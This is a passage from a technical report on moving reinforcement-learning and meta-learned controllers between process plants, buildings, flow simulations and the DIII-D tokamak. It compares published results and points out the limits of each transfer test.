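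The collapse probably happens because of the critic, a second network that estimates how much reward will follow from each situation. PPO makes an action more likely if its result was better than the critic's estimate. After a move, these estimates still fit the old task, so the updates can push the policy in the wrong direction until the critic has adapted. *ADEPT* first copied the old policy into a new network by imitation, then trained the critic alone for a while, and then let the policy change only in small steps. The small steps prevented the collapse, while the other two measures improved success and made the adaptation faster and more stable.

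*Reinforcement Learning Enables Scaling Generalist Robot Policy Improvement* (2026) reports a slower form of the problem. At first, a critic already trained on 64 tasks gave a much higher success rate on unfamiliar objects and scenes than a critic that started from random values. After one more round of training the advantage was gone, and from then on the critic that started from random values did better. The paper suggests that long training may have made the network harder to change, but does not establish the cause. A plant owner who compared the two critics only in the first days would have chosen the one that did worse later.

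The reactor test included a policy trained from scratch, and the paper reported no negative transfer. But the reactor's volume changed by only 2.5%, so the transferred policy had little old knowledge that could have misled it.

### Learning to tune PI controllers across a family of processes

The network that tunes PI controllers on unfamiliar processes is an example of meta-learning. In *Meta-Reinforcement Learning for the Tuning of PI Controllers*, McClement, Lawrence and colleagues (2022) trained it on processes that, like the heated tank, are described by a gain, a time constant and a dead time. The gains and time constants ranged from 0.25 to 1.0, in arbitrary units, and the dead time ranged from zero to the length of the time constant.

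Each training episode began with a random process from this family and a PI controller with very weak settings. The setpoint jumped between −1 and 1 every 11 units of time. Every 2.75 units, the network received the current PI settings, the present error and the accumulated error, and adjusted the settings. It never received the process gain or the dead time, so to choose good settings it had to infer them from how the error had responded so far. This required memory, so the network was recurrent, meaning that it carried a set of 100 numbers from each step to the next.

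Training penalized deviations of the output from a target response that was twice as slow as the process. It also penalized changes to the settings, which encouraged the network to settle on fixed values. The critic received the true gain, time constant and dead time, which made training more efficient, but only the tuning network runs on the plant. Training took 750,000 simulated episodes.

McClement and colleagues then examined the 100 numbers in the network's memory. Two combinations of these numbers accounted for 98% of their variation. Plotted against each other, the two combinations formed a grid, with process gain varying along one direction and time constant along the other, so the network had evidently learned to estimate both. Each episode starts with the memory in the high-gain region of the grid, so the first settings are cautious.

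The network's final settings come close to those from Skogestad and Grimholt's SIMC tuning rule, which an engineer could apply after a single step test. For the process that the network handled best, it set the controller gain to 0.876, where the rule gives 0.909. For the worst, it set the gain to 1.227 instead of 1.667, about a quarter lower. The network's advantage is that nobody has to do the step test. Depending on the process, its settings took between one and 13 setpoint changes to come within 10% of their final values, although even the slowest were reasonable after the first change.

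In two tests, the process changed during operation. When the time constant rose gradually from 0.4 to 1.0, the mean squared tracking error was 0.006 with the network adjusting the settings and 0.0673 with the old settings fixed. The paper calls this a 100-fold improvement, but its own figures show an improvement of about elevenfold. When the process gain jumped from 0.5 to 1.0, the error was 0.0032 with the network and 0.0290 with the old settings.

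The fixed settings were in little danger of making the loop unstable in the second test. The arithmetic used for the heated tank shows why. With SIMC settings and a target response twice as slow as the process, the gain margin is

π·(2τ + θ) / (2θ),

where τ is the time constant and θ the dead time. The margin is smallest when θ equals τ, and even then it is 4.7, so a doubled process gain leaves 2.4. The network therefore improved the tracking of a loop that was already robust. Whether it could rescue an aggressively tuned loop that had begun to swing is a different question.

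#### Fitting a new plant into the family

A real plant will rarely have a gain between 0.25 and 1.0 in the network's units, so someone has to rescale its signals. McClement and colleagues show how with a simulated water tank, whose level behaves roughly like a process with a gain of 1.7, a time constant of 55 seconds and a dead time of 13 seconds. They assumed that the engineer had only a crude model with a gain of 1.2, a time constant of 30 seconds and no dead time. They used it to scale the signals and to choose how often the network would act, so that a plant matching the crude model would appear to the network with a gain and a time constant of 0.5 each. The value that the network meets is then

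apparent value = 0.5 × true value / estimated value.

The true gain appears as 0.71 and the true time constant as 0.92, both inside the training range. The network found reasonable settings after one setpoint change and had nearly finished adjusting after about four minutes. Measurement noise of ±1 cm made little difference, although the network was trained without it.

The formula also shows how accurate the crude model must be. Because the training range runs from 0.25 to 1.0, each of the model's estimates can be wrong by up to a factor of two in either direction. The estimate of the time constant was wrong by a factor of 1.8, barely within this limit. If the engineer had guessed 25 seconds, the true plant would have appeared with a time constant of 1.1, outside the training range. The water-tank test doesn't show how the controller performs outside that range, because the rescaling had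 put the tank inside it.

The heated tank with twice the gain and dead time does fall within range. If the source plant's gain is scaled to 0.5, the target plant's gain becomes 1.0, the top of the range, and its dead time is only a fifth of its time constant. The fixed PI controller failed on the target plant, but a tuner that starts from weak settings could probably find suitable ones.

Other plants fall outside the family, however good the estimates are. The family contains no process that accumulates its input without limit, as a tank does when a pump draws a constant flow from it, and none with a dead time longer than its time constant. McClement and colleagues list accumulating processes, more complicated dynamics, training on noise and disturbances, and a closer study of stability as later work. The network also learns only when the process is changing. Their tests changed the setpoint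 regularly, but many plants hold one setpoint for weeks, and the settings would then adapt more slowly.

*Cross-Platform Learnable Fuzzy Gain-Scheduled Proportional-Integral-Derivative Controller Tuning via Physics-Constrained Meta-Learning* (2025) extends the idea from process plants to robots and adds a stage of reinforcement learning for adaptation. The paper argues that automatic searches for good PID settings work, but that they take a lot of computation and have to be repeated for every new machine.

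### Building a PID controller into the policy

McClement's tuner is meant to settle on one group of settings for each process. *Control-Informed Reinforcement Learning for Chemical Processes* (Bloor, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) describes a design, called CIRL, that is meant to also change the settings with the operating point. A small network reads the recent measurements and setpoints and chooses the settings of two PID controllers, which then calculate the control actions. The network can choose new settings at each 12.5-second step. This is similar to gain scheduling, in which engineers have long used look-up tables of settings for different operating regions. Because the PID formula is fixed, the controller responds to the error even if the network is poorly trained.

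The test process is a simulated reactor in which substance A turns into the product B, which then turns into the waste C. One PID controller adjusts the coolant temperature to control the concentration of B, and a second adjusts the feed flow to control the volume. CIRL was trained on setpoints for B from 0.1 to 0.8 mol/m³. The tests compared it with a single set of PID settings, optimised for the same setpoints, and with a larger network that chose the control actions directly. The scores in the table add up the penalties for missing the setpoint and for control effort, so values closer to zero are better.

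| Test | CIRL | Fixed PID | Network without PID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setpoints 0.075, 0.45 and 0.75 | −1.33 | −1.77 | −2.08 |
| Setpoints from 0.45 up to 0.88 | −4.04 | −6.81 | – |
| The same, after CIRL trained on the higher range | −2.07 | – | – |
| Feed concentration changes to 1.75 mol/m³ | −1.38 | – | −1.76 |

In the first test, CIRL did best and the network without PID did worst, with particularly poor tracking at the setpoint of 0.075. But that was the only setpoint outside the training range, and it was just slightly outside. Bloor and colleagues call CIRL's advantage over the fixed PID controller marginal and suggest that the PID controller may have been over-tuned.

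In the second test, heating the reactor normally produces more B. When the coolant is hotter than about 390 K, however, B turns into C so quickly that further heating lowers the concentration of B, and the process gain changes sign. A controller that still responds to a shortage of B with more heat makes the shortage worse. CIRL and the fixed PID controller both kept a large positive gain and became unstable. A margin like the one calculated for the heated tank would not help, however large, because it only covers changes in the size of the gain.

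When Bloor and colleagues added this region to the training, CIRL learned to lower its gain there, and the loop was stable. This works only if the simulator puts the maximum in the right place. At another plant, a different catalyst or a dirtier heat-exchange surface could move the maximum to another coolant temperature. A policy trained on the first plant's maximum could then apply a positive gain on the wrong side of the new one.

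The feed test is the most like a move to a different plant, because a richer feed changes how the reactor responds and the policy receives no measurement of feed concentration. CIRL again did better than the network without PID, which missed its setpoints both before and after the change. But both controllers had trained with feed concentrations of 1.5, 1.6 and 1.9, so the test value of 1.75 was inside the training range.

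CIRL also relies on the target plant having the same pairing of actions and measurements. Bloor and colleagues chose theirs with a relative gain array, a standard calculation of how strongly each action affects each measurement when other loops are also working. Their reactor is an easy case because its two loops barely interact. If the feed flow at the target plant also had a strong effect on the concentration, the two controllers would disturb each other, and the network could change their settings but not the pairing. The permitted range for each setting is also specific to the source plant. If the target plant has ten times the process gain, the suitable setting may fall within a small fraction of that range, where the network has had little training.

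### A flow controller at a higher Reynolds number

*Heuristic Learning for Active Flow Control Using Coding Agents* (Garnier, Viquerat and Hachem, July 2026) gives figures for a controller before and after adaptation, using a simulated cylinder in a flowing fluid. Vortices form behind the cylinder, increase its drag and push it from side to side. A controller can weaken them with small jets on the cylinder's surface. The flow pattern depends largely on the Reynolds number, which is the flow speed times the cylinder's diameter divided by the fluid's viscosity.

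The controller in this study was a short program with explicit formulas. A coding agent, which is a language model that writes and runs software, wrote the program, tested it in the simulator and revised it. This differs from training a neural network, but the formulas and their numerical values were still chosen through trials on one process, so the controller may also fail when moved to a new plant.

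Garnier and colleagues developed the controller at a Reynolds number of 100 and ran it unchanged at 250, where it scored −0.618. A limited further search, starting from the old program and the records of earlier trials, raised the score to 0.243.

The score is based on the reward in FluidGym, a collection of flow simulators that *Plug-and-Play Benchmarking of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for Large-Scale Flow Control* (2026) introduced. In simplified form,

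reward = drag without control − drag with control − w × sideways force,

where w sets the weight of the last term. With no control at all, the drag terms cancel and the sideways force remains, so the reward is below zero. The score of −0.618 therefore doesn't prove that the transferred controller was worse than none. A positive score does mean that the reduction in drag outweighed the penalty. Scores at different Reynolds numbers are hard to compare, because the uncontrolled flow differs. The original program scored −0.124 at 100, lower than its adapted version at 250, and still reduced drag substantially.

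In a second, milder case, the controller's job was to reduce the heat carried upwards by the motion of a fluid layer with heaters below it. Garnier and colleagues raised the Rayleigh number, which measures how strongly heating drives the motion, to five times its original value. The unchanged controller scored 0.497 and the adapted one 0.694.

In a third case, a controller for a falling liquid film was moved from five jets to ten. Its formula kept the same structure, and the search changed four numbers. The delay between measurement and action fell from 11 steps to 8, and the gain fell from 0.348 to 0.28. The other two changes affected how the controller smoothed its actions and how their strength varied along the row of jets. An engineer would also retune the delay and the gain on the heated tank.

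Flow controllers can also transfer without any adaptation. In *Plug-and-Play Benchmarking*, a policy trained on a two-dimensional cylinder controlled each of eight sets of jets along a three-dimensional one. It reduced drag more than policies trained in three dimensions at the easiest and hardest of three levels, and slightly less than the best of them at the middle level. In another test, policies trained in a small channel did much better in a large one than policies trained in the large one. Both kinds of policy act on local measurements, and the flow near each jet or section of wall probably behaves much as it did in training, however large the domain is. A higher Reynolds number, by contrast, changes the flow everywhere, including near the jets.

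### What the simulated changes leave out

The people who design a controller usually also choose the changes used to test it. They know the training range when they choose, and they can only choose changes that their simulator can represent. A volume change of 2.5% and a feed concentration between two training values were both chosen this way. A more demanding test would use differences found in surveys of real pairs of plants, or changes chosen by someone outside the project.

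The available simulators also limit what can be tested. *Safe Deployment of Offline Reinforcement Learning via Input Convex Action Correction* (2025) notes that two recent collections of process-control benchmarks had no product grade transitions, in which a plant switches from making one version of its product to another. These switches are common in polymer production, and operators often control them manually, so records of them contain a wider variety of actions than records of steady operation. The paper adds a simulated polymerisation reactor that includes grade transitions.

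*HOFLON* tests its method on two very different processes, starting up a polymerisation reactor and changing the grade on a paper machine. In both, it did better on average than the best run in the historical records. This is evidence for method transfer, since each controller learned from its own process's records. Moving a trained controller raises a difficulty, because HOFLON learns which combinations of readings and actions occurred in the past and penalises departures from them. At another plant, the penalty would favour the source plant's past operation, even where the target plant needs different actions.

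Most of the tests change a parameter but keep the same equations. A second reactor in series or a recycle pipe would add terms to the equations, and sometimes new measurements and actions. The falling film with ten jets is a partial exception, and its controller needed a new search before it matched its earlier performance. Larger changes in the number of sensors and actions are easier to study in simulated buildings.

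The tests also assume that the instruments work. Bloor and colleagues add noise to every measurement, and McClement and colleagues try noise on the water level, but random noise averages out over time, unlike the error from a faulty instrument. A PID layer holds the wrong reading at the setpoint, so the true value is off, and fine-tuning can't correct this if the reward depends on the same instrument.

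A sensor that sticks at one value could be worse for a controller that adapts. The measurement stops responding to the controller, which looks the same as a process with a very low gain. A meta-learned tuner would probably make the controller more aggressive, as it should when the gain really is low. When the sensor came free, the controller's settings would be far too aggressive for the real plant.

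## Tests on simulated buildings

Two office buildings can differ in wall thickness and also in their numbers of rooms, thermometers and air vents, so a policy moved from one to the other may have the wrong number of inputs and outputs. The reactor tests mostly avoided this problem. Buildings are also convenient to simulate. Judging by timings from Taboga and colleagues, EnergyPlus, a widely used building simulator, can run a house through a 90-day winter in about half a second. But Jeen, Abate and Cullen (2022), in *Low Emission Building Control with Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning*, say that describing a particular building accurately can take an expert months, and is impossible without knowing its layout and thermal properties. An owner who could move a working policy from another building would avoid most of that work.

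### Six thousand buildings

Most earlier collections of simulated buildings had between one and about thirty models. Building2Building, which Taboga and colleagues published in July 2026, has 6,000, with 1,000 of each of six types. The houses follow the statistics of Québec's housing stock. The commercial buildings are variants of standard reference designs at 16 North American locations, and they differ in size, window area, insulation and air leakage. Nine tenths of the buildings are for training and the rest are for testing.

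| Building type | Controlled zones | Control actions | Inputs to the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| House | 1 | 2 | 9–11 |
| Fast-food restaurant | 2 | 4 | 10 |
| Warehouse | 3 | 5 | 10 |
| Retail store | 5 | 9 | 12 |
| Small office | 5 | 10 | 13 |
| Medium office | 15 | 36 | 25 |

A zone is a part of the building with its own temperature control. In a small office, each zone has its own heating and cooling unit, and the policy sets the temperature and flow of the air the unit supplies. In a medium office, central systems each supply several zones, so one action can affect several rooms. The policy's inputs are the weather, the time and date, the zone temperatures and the energy used.

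The benchmark defines four kinds of transfer:

- **Changed goals.** The building stays the same, but the reward gains or loses an energy penalty, or the target temperature changes from a constant 21 °C to one that follows occupancy or varies at random.
- **Changed dynamics.** The policy moves to a building of the same type with a different climate, size and construction.
- **Changed actions.** A policy that learned to control only the airflow in a small office has to control the supply temperature as well, which raises the number of actions from five to ten. Another version goes from ten to five.
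- **Cross-domain transfer.** The policy moves to another type of building, for example from retail stores to warehouses or from small offices to medium ones.

Taboga and colleagues report transfer results for changed dynamics and for one policy that works across several types of building. They include the other tasks for later researchers to use.

The tests compare every policy with a conventional reactive controller. This controller uses PI loops to adjust the airflow in each zone and a simple rule to raise or lower the supply temperature in small steps according to demand. An automatic search tuned the controller on the test buildings, with one group of settings for each building type and climate. A policy's score is its total penalty divided by the reactive controller's, so a score below 1 means the policy performed better.

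### How policies did on buildings they had not trained on

Training a policy on the building where it will run doesn't guarantee that it beats conventional control. Taboga and colleagues used PPO to train separate policies on eight buildings of each type, for each of four combinations of goals in each of two seasons. Each policy trained for 5 million steps, or about 48 simulated years. For retail stores this gives 64 comparisons, and the learned policy did better in two of them. For houses with a constant target temperature and no energy penalty, the median score was 0.09 in one season and 3.23 in the other. A transferred policy may therefore lose to the reactive controller because the training method does badly on that type of building, even if the transfer itself worked.

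When the dynamics change, it is fairer to compare a transferred policy with one trained on the target itself. Taboga and colleagues made this comparison on 100 unseen houses in winter, with a constant target temperature and no energy penalty. They trained a specialist policy for each house, which is method transfer. They also trained a general policy, moving it to a new house from the training set after every simulated winter. They trained a second general policy in the same way but also gave it a few facts about the current house, including its floor area and year of construction. Both general policies then ran on the test houses without further training, which is zero-shot transfer after domain randomisation.

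The specialists did best by a substantial margin, followed by the policy that received the facts about each house and then the one without them. All three kept temperatures near the target in most houses, but both general policies failed in a few of the 100, while the specialists performed consistently. The paper shows these results in graphs and gives no numbers in the text. For an owner, the few failures matter more than the median, and the results don't show how to identify in advance the houses where a general policy will fail.

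The size of the gap may partly reflect the training budget. Each policy trained for 4 million steps, or about 154 winters. A specialist spent all of them in one house, while a general policy spent about one winter in each house, so it can't have visited many more than 154 of the 900 available. But training 100 specialists took 100 times as many steps as training one general policy. The facts about the house are also easy to get, since an owner can look up floor area and age without measuring anything on the heating system.

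Taboga and colleagues write that policies trained in one building rarely transfer to others. Their experiments don't test this directly, because they trained both general policies on many buildings. A company with one existing installation would have only that plant to train on, which is a harder starting point.

### Different numbers of sensors and actions

An ordinary neural network has a fixed number of inputs and outputs. In the test on houses, which had between 9 and 11 inputs, Taboga and colleagues added zeros to make every list the same length. Adding zeros doesn't help much between a restaurant with four actions and an office with 36, because numbers in the same position in the two lists have nothing to do with each other.

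Building2Building therefore also describes each building as a graph, a set of parts and the connections between them. Every part has a type, such as a thermal zone or a kind of heating unit, and each type has its own list of measurements, actions and fixed properties. A zone's fixed properties include the share of its wall area taken up by windows.

The policy that Taboga and colleagues built on this description works in three steps. A small encoder for each type of part turns the part's measurements into a list of numbers of standard length. A transformer, the kind of network that language models use, then combines the lists, so that the state of one room can influence what happens in another. A decoder for each type then turns the result for each part into control actions. All parts of the same type share an encoder and a decoder, so a building with twice as many zones needs no new outputs.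 The third chiller in the earlier cooling plant example would be one more part of a known type. A heat pump would still need its own encoder and decoder, which would have to be trained.

One such policy trained for a million steps on retail stores, restaurants, small offices and medium offices together, in winter and without an energy penalty. It then ran on 20 unseen buildings and beat the reactive controller on some of them. This shows that one network can control buildings with different numbers of actions. It is weaker evidence about unfamiliar building types, because the paper doesn't report how the policy did on a type left out of training. The paper also doesn't compare it with policies trained on a single type, so the effect on performance of sharing one policy across four types is unknown.

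### Moving half of the policy

An older design transfers only part of the network. *One for Many* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2020) splits the policy into a front end that sets how much each room's temperature should change and a back end that converts those changes into control actions.

Every 15 minutes, the front end reads the time, one zone's temperature, and the present and forecast outdoor temperature and sunshine. It then chooses one of 22 ranges for the planned temperature change in that zone. Twenty are equal ranges between −2 and +2 °C, and the other two cover changes beyond each end. The same front end handles every zone, so it can move from a building with four zones to one with seven. Without this sharing, a standard network would need a separate output for every combination of choices, or 234,256 outputs (22⁴) for four zones and about 2.5 billion for seven.

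The back end is an inverse model of the building. It takes the planned temperature changes and the current readings, and chooses the airflow level in each zone that should produce those changes. To train it, Xu and colleagues ran a simple on-off controller in the target building for two weeks. Each record contains an action and the temperature change that followed, and the back end learns to predict the action from the change. They also added artificial records that paired the largest temperature drop with maximum cooling, so that the network would respond correctly at that extreme.

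Because the back end learns how the building responds, it doesn't need records of good control. In one test, the training records came from an on-off controller with such a high switching temperature that rooms were outside the comfort range 99% of the time. The back end did as well as one trained on records from an on-off controller that almost always kept rooms within the range. This is an advantage over offline RL methods that keep a new policy close to past behaviour. In this report's terms, the front end is policy transfer and the back end is method transfer.

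#### Results and failures

Xu and colleagues tested the design in EnergyPlus with August weather from Riverside, California. The comfort range was 19 to 24 °C, and they considered a controller acceptable if each zone was outside that range less than 5% of the time. The front end trained for 150 simulated months on the source building, which had four zones. The table gives energy costs in the paper's units.

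| Target | On-off controller | Moved policy | After one month of fine-tuning | Moved policy's time outside range, worst zone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four zones, new layout and walls | 374 | 338 | 297 | 0.07% |
| Four zones, new room sizes as well | 361 | 340 | 331 | 0.28% |
| Five zones | 374 | 340 | 323 | 2.3% |
| Seven zones | 393 | 332 | 330 | 2.8% |
| Source building with twice the cooling capacity | 318 | 316 | 269 | 0% |

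In the four new buildings, the moved policy cost 6 to 15% less to run than the on-off controller before any fine-tuning. In the first of these buildings, Xu and colleagues also tried moving a standard policy without splitting it. That failed even though the building had the same number of zones as the source, so every input and output had a match. Depending on the zone, rooms were outside the comfort range 10 to 24% of the time, by as much as 5.2 °C.

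Doubling the cooling capacity caused no discomfort but removed almost all of the saving, so checking temperatures alone would not have revealed the problem. The moved policy cost 0.4% less than the on-off controller, and the saving reached 15% only after a month of fine-tuning. Fine-tuning also reduced the comfort margin. In the first building, the worst zone's time outside the range rose from 0.07% to 4.1%, slightly below the limit.

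The serious failures came from a change of weather, in the same four-zone building:

| Weather in training | Weather in use | Average time outside range | Energy cost | Cost for a policy trained on the weather in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Riverside | Los Angeles | 0% | 105 | 82 |
| Riverside | Buffalo | 0% | 134 | 102 |
| Los Angeles | Riverside | 72% | 158 | 297 |
| Buffalo | Riverside | 55% | 180 | 297 |

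Riverside is hotter and its temperature varies more. Policies trained in the milder cities spent little more than half of what the Riverside climate required, and let the rooms overheat. Xu and colleagues conclude that a policy moves easily from variable weather to steadier weather but not the other way. The Riverside policy did keep everyone comfortable in Los Angeles and Buffalo, but its energy bills there were 28% and 32% higher, respectively, than those of policies trained on the local weather.

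The proposed remedy is to train the front end on weather from the target building's region. This is sensible, but it means the front end, which was supposed to move unchanged, must be retrained for a new climate. The simulations also left out the heat people give off, which varies greatly between, say, a classroom and a storeroom.

### Moving a forecast between seasons and climates

*ADAPT* (Yang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) addresses the weather problem with a model that forecasts indoor conditions. Before each action, the model predicts how temperatures will change if the controller leaves the equipment as it is. The controller, which learns by RL, receives this forecast along with the current readings. The forecast gives it some information about the heat stored in walls and furniture, which no thermometer measures directly.

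Yang and colleagues train the forecast model on recorded data, but also penalise forecasts that break a simple heat balance. For each zone,

heat capacity × rate of temperature change = heat from neighbouring zones + heat from outdoors + sunshine + heat from people + heating or cooling + a small unexplained remainder.

Training estimates the coefficients, such as how easily heat passes through the outer wall. The idea is that a wall conducts heat the same way in July and January, whereas many other patterns in summer records disappear in winter.

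When training and testing were in the same season, ADAPT's controller used 7.3% less energy than the best competing method and reduced discomfort by 30.2%. The tests used a simulated seven-zone office, calibrated with more than 9,000 records from a real one in Hebei, China. These figures don't measure transfer, because the controller was tested in conditions similar to those it was trained in.

For transfer between seasons, the paper gives errors in the forecasts. They are root-mean-square errors as a percentage of the average value, for room temperature:

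| Forecast model | Summer to winter | Winter to summer |
|---|---|---|
| ADAPT | 11.6% | 6.8% |
| ADAPT without the heat balance | 16.1% | 9.6% |
| Two other neural networks | 43–45% | 34–38% |

The heat balance reduced the error by a little under a third in both directions. The error differed more between ADAPT's type of network, a diffusion model that builds up its forecast from random noise in small steps, and the other two types. When Yang and colleagues gave the heat balance five times as much weight, the winter-to-summer error rose from 6.8% to 9.3%, almost as high as without the heat balance. Even the best results may not be good enough. If the percentages refer to degrees Celsius, an 11.6% error at 20 °C is 2.3 °C, which is large for a forecast only 15 minutes ahead.

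The paper shows the resulting control performance only in graphs. ADAPT gave the best balance of energy, comfort and smooth operation after a change of season. It also gave higher savings and fewer temperature violations when moved between Stockholm and Arizona in either direction. Yang and colleagues describe the loss in performance compared with familiar conditions as marginal.

The paper doesn't state whether the RL controller trained under the source conditions or the target's. All the forecast models in the comparison worked with the same type of controller, and its training took a million steps, or about nine and a half years at the office's five-minute interval. If the controller trained under the target conditions, this is a study of moving a forecast model, and an owner would still have to train a new policy.

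The changes were also limited. The office was the same building in both seasons, with the same rooms, sensors and fans. The heat-balance coefficients should hold there all year, but they would need new estimates at a different building. The move between Stockholm and Arizona used a windowless data centre, where most of the heat comes from the servers in any climate. Outdoor temperature still matters because the data centre can use cool outside air, but it probably matters less than in an ordinary office.

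### Learning at the new building instead

There would be little reason to move a policy if one could learn quickly enough at the target building. Jeen and colleagues make this argument with PEARL, a method that starts with no simulator, records or pre-trained policy. They call it zero-shot control because no training happens before installation, but the controller then learns on site every day, which a policy in zero-shot transfer does not.

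PEARL spends its first three hours exploring. It uses several neural networks to predict how the building will respond, and chooses the actions on which their predictions differ most, since those should be the most informative. After that it uses the networks to plan ahead, as in MPC, and updates them at the end of each day. Jeen and colleagues ran it for a year in three simulated buildings and compared it with a simple rule-based controller and with an RL policy that had trained for ten years in a simulator of the same building.

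| Building | Rule-based | PEARL | Pre-trained in the same building |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed-use, Athens | 68.1 t CO₂ | 46.7 t | 45.5 t |
| Office, Athens | 9.6 t | 10.5 t | 8.1 t |
| Seminar centre, Denmark | 19.7 t | 20.0 t | 19.8 t |

PEARL cut emissions by 31% in the mixed-use building and raised them by 9% and 1% in the other two. Jeen and colleagues attribute the reduction to the mixed-use building's adjustable airflow. In the other buildings, the controller could change only temperature setpoints, and simple rules already did that well. The researchers suggest using RL only in buildings with enough things to control. PEARL kept the average temperature within range on at least 98% of days in every building. Three other RL methods that also started without prior knowledge did much worse on comfort in most cases, and PPO missed the range on 32% to 51% of days.

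The pre-trained policy had lower emissions than PEARL in all three buildings. It emitted 23% less in the office, but the differences in the other two were small. This comparison favors pre-training more than a real move would, because the simulator matched the target exactly. A policy from another building would have done worse, but the study doesn't measure by how much.

Three hours of exploration also taught PEARL less than its good annual figures suggest. In a separate test, the networks' predictions became noticeably better than those of untrained networks only after 72 hours, so the annual figures must come mostly from what PEARL learned later, in normal operation. An annual total can hide a poor first week, which would be unacceptable to a reactor's operators even if a building's occupants might tolerate it.

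Jeen's doctoral thesis, *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2024), gives a more general reason for working without prior data. Simulators learned from records are only approximately right and can be badly wrong outside the recorded conditions, so some mismatch with the real world is inevitable. This is a reason not to rely on a transferred policy alone, but a controller could still start from one, and starting with reasonable behaviour could avoid some of PEARL's early mistakes.

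### The cost function has to fit the building too

Method transfer reuses the cost function, and the same formula can ask for different things in different buildings. In Building2Building, the reward for each step is roughly

−(average squared temperature error) − w × (energy used ÷ the reactive controller's average energy use).

The division is meant to make one value of w suitable for both large and small buildings. Taboga and colleagues tested values of 0, 0.5, 1 and 5 on two types of building. In the medium office, even high values hardly changed the temperatures. At high values in the small office, the policy learned to save energy by switching off the heating and cooling.

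A short calculation suggests why. With w = 5, holding the target exactly while using as much energy as the reactive controller gives a penalty of 5 points per step. Switching everything off gives a penalty equal to the square of the temperature error, which is less than 5 as long as the error stays below √5, or 2.2 °C. With w = 0.5, that limit is 0.7 °C. The limits are the same in every building, but how far the temperature drifts with the equipment off depends on the insulation, the climate and the heat produced inside. A formula that leads to sensible control in one building can therefore make switching off the best policy in another. Further training would not correct this, because the policy is already doing what the formula rewards.

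Taboga and colleagues chose 0.5 because it produced no such policies in their small set of test buildings. They cite a 2025 review by Eisuke Togashi on reward functions for heating and cooling to support the point that engineers often tune these weights by hand for each building. A supplier who promises to retrain at every site should also allow time for this tuning.

### From buildings to chemical plants

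Room temperature is easier to control than reactor temperature. More heating always makes a room warmer, but in the reactor with the unwanted second reaction, more heat could raise or lower the amount of product. A room also changes slowly, so a controller that acts every 5 or 15 minutes has time to correct a mistake. Without control, a room drifts towards the outdoor temperature and stays there, whereas some chemical reactions give off more heat as they get hotter and can get out of control.

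The same temperature error can therefore be more dangerous in a chemical plant than in a building. When the unsplit policy in *One for Many* missed the comfort range by 5.2 °C, the office was too hot. A reactor that is 5.2 °C too hot produces heat about 43% faster, by the common rule of thumb that a reaction's rate doubles with every 10 °C. Its cooling may not remove the heat fast enough. Trials that are acceptable in a building, such as PEARL's deliberate choice of unfamiliar actions, would need much tighter limits in a chemical plant.

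The solutions to the problem of different sensors and actions should carry over to chemical plants better than the numerical results. A graph could also describe a chemical plant, as a set of connected vessels, pumps and heat exchangers. The obstacle is training data, because the general policies in Building2Building could draw on thousands of simulated buildings, which a program generated from published standards and housing statistics. A chemical company would have to write such a generator from its own designs, and its plants might have too little in common for one policy to learn from all of them.

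The split into a front end and a back end has a different weakness, which is that it needs records in which the control action varies. Two weeks of records are enough here because an on-off controller constantly switches between full cooling and none, which shows how each room responds. A good PI loop on a chemical plant may hold its valve nearly still for weeks. Unless the operators moved the valves on purpose for a while, an inverse model trained on those records would have little to learn from, like the model of the two pumps that always ran at the same speed.

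## Controllers trained in simulation and run on real machines

If we treat a simulator as the source plant and the machine it models as the target, running a simulator-trained policy on that machine tests transfer on real hardware. According to *Zero-shot Transfer of Reinforcement Learning Control Policies for the Swing-Up and Stabilization* (2026), a study of balancing a pole on a moving cart, such policies can rarely run on a physical system without fine-tuning because of model error, sensor noise and disturbances.

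In nearly all of these tests, engineers built the simulator for the same machine that the policy later controlled. A success therefore shows that the policy tolerates model error and changed conditions, but gives little evidence of how it would perform at a second plant with different equipment.

### Domain randomisation on the DIII-D tokamak

A tokamak is a ring-shaped vessel that uses magnetic fields to keep a plasma, a gas hot enough for atomic nuclei to fuse, away from its walls. Some magnets confine the plasma, and the controller adjusts others to set the plasma's shape and position.

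Subbotin, Sorokin and colleagues (2025) trained policies for DIII-D, a tokamak in San Diego. The standard controller calculates the plasma's outline from magnetic measurements and then corrects it with PID loops. The policy skips this calculation. It receives the raw magnetic readings and coil currents, and sends commands to 18 coils every 0.25 milliseconds. It trained in a simulator of the plasma's magnetic field and temperature, in episodes of up to one second:

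1. The simulator loaded a plasma state reconstructed from a past discharge, which is one run of the tokamak. One policy had 119 such states to start from, and later ones had 2,230.
2. It changed the state at random. The temperatures at the plasma's centre could be anywhere from 1,000 to 5,000 electronvolts (about 12 to 58 million °C), and those at the edge from 10 to 300. The effective charge, which rises with impurities, ranged from 1 to 4. Each coil current could shift by up to 100 amperes either way.
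3. While the policy acted, the simulator added random noise to every reading, at levels taken from real measurements.
4. The reward depended on how close the plasma's outline, its centre and its X-point (where the magnetic boundary crosses itself) were to their targets. The training algorithm adjusted the policy, and the next episode began with new random values.

Training a policy took about 500,000 control steps, or less than a day on a small computer cluster. The policy never received the temperatures, so it had to learn responses that worked across the whole range or infer the conditions from the magnetic readings.

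The first group of policies trained without simulated external heating. The simulated plasma cooled during every episode, so training included little sustained high pressure. On the real tokamak, their errors in the plasma's outline and centre position stayed below 2 cm at low pressure and grew as the pressure rose. In one discharge with more heating than the reference case, the centre stayed in place but the outer boundary moved much closer to the wall. Another policy trained with only short 2-megawatt bursts of heating. It kept control under continuous heating of 7.5 megawatts, with larger errors that disappeared when the heating stopped.

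Subbotin and colleagues used measured temperature and density profiles for the second group of policies, multiplying them by a random factor of up to four and holding them constant through each episode. In the tests, the average error in the outline was below 1.2 cm in most discharges, and errors did not grow with pressure. The likely reason errors did not grow is better coverage of high pressures, but these policies were also trained on different discharges and used fewer sensors, so comparing the two groups doesn't isolate the cause.

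The X-point was still typically about 4 cm off vertically, compared with 0.4 cm horizontally. The researchers attribute the vertical error to the distribution of current at the plasma's edge, which the training procedure did not control. Randomising the temperatures and coil currents did not prepare the policy for differences in that distribution.

Subbotin and colleagues suggest that the training ranges could define the operating envelope of a future fusion power station, with protection systems taking over whenever the plasma left those ranges. But some of the randomised quantities, such as temperature, are rarely available in real time, and without those measurements a protection system can't detect when a limit has been crossed.

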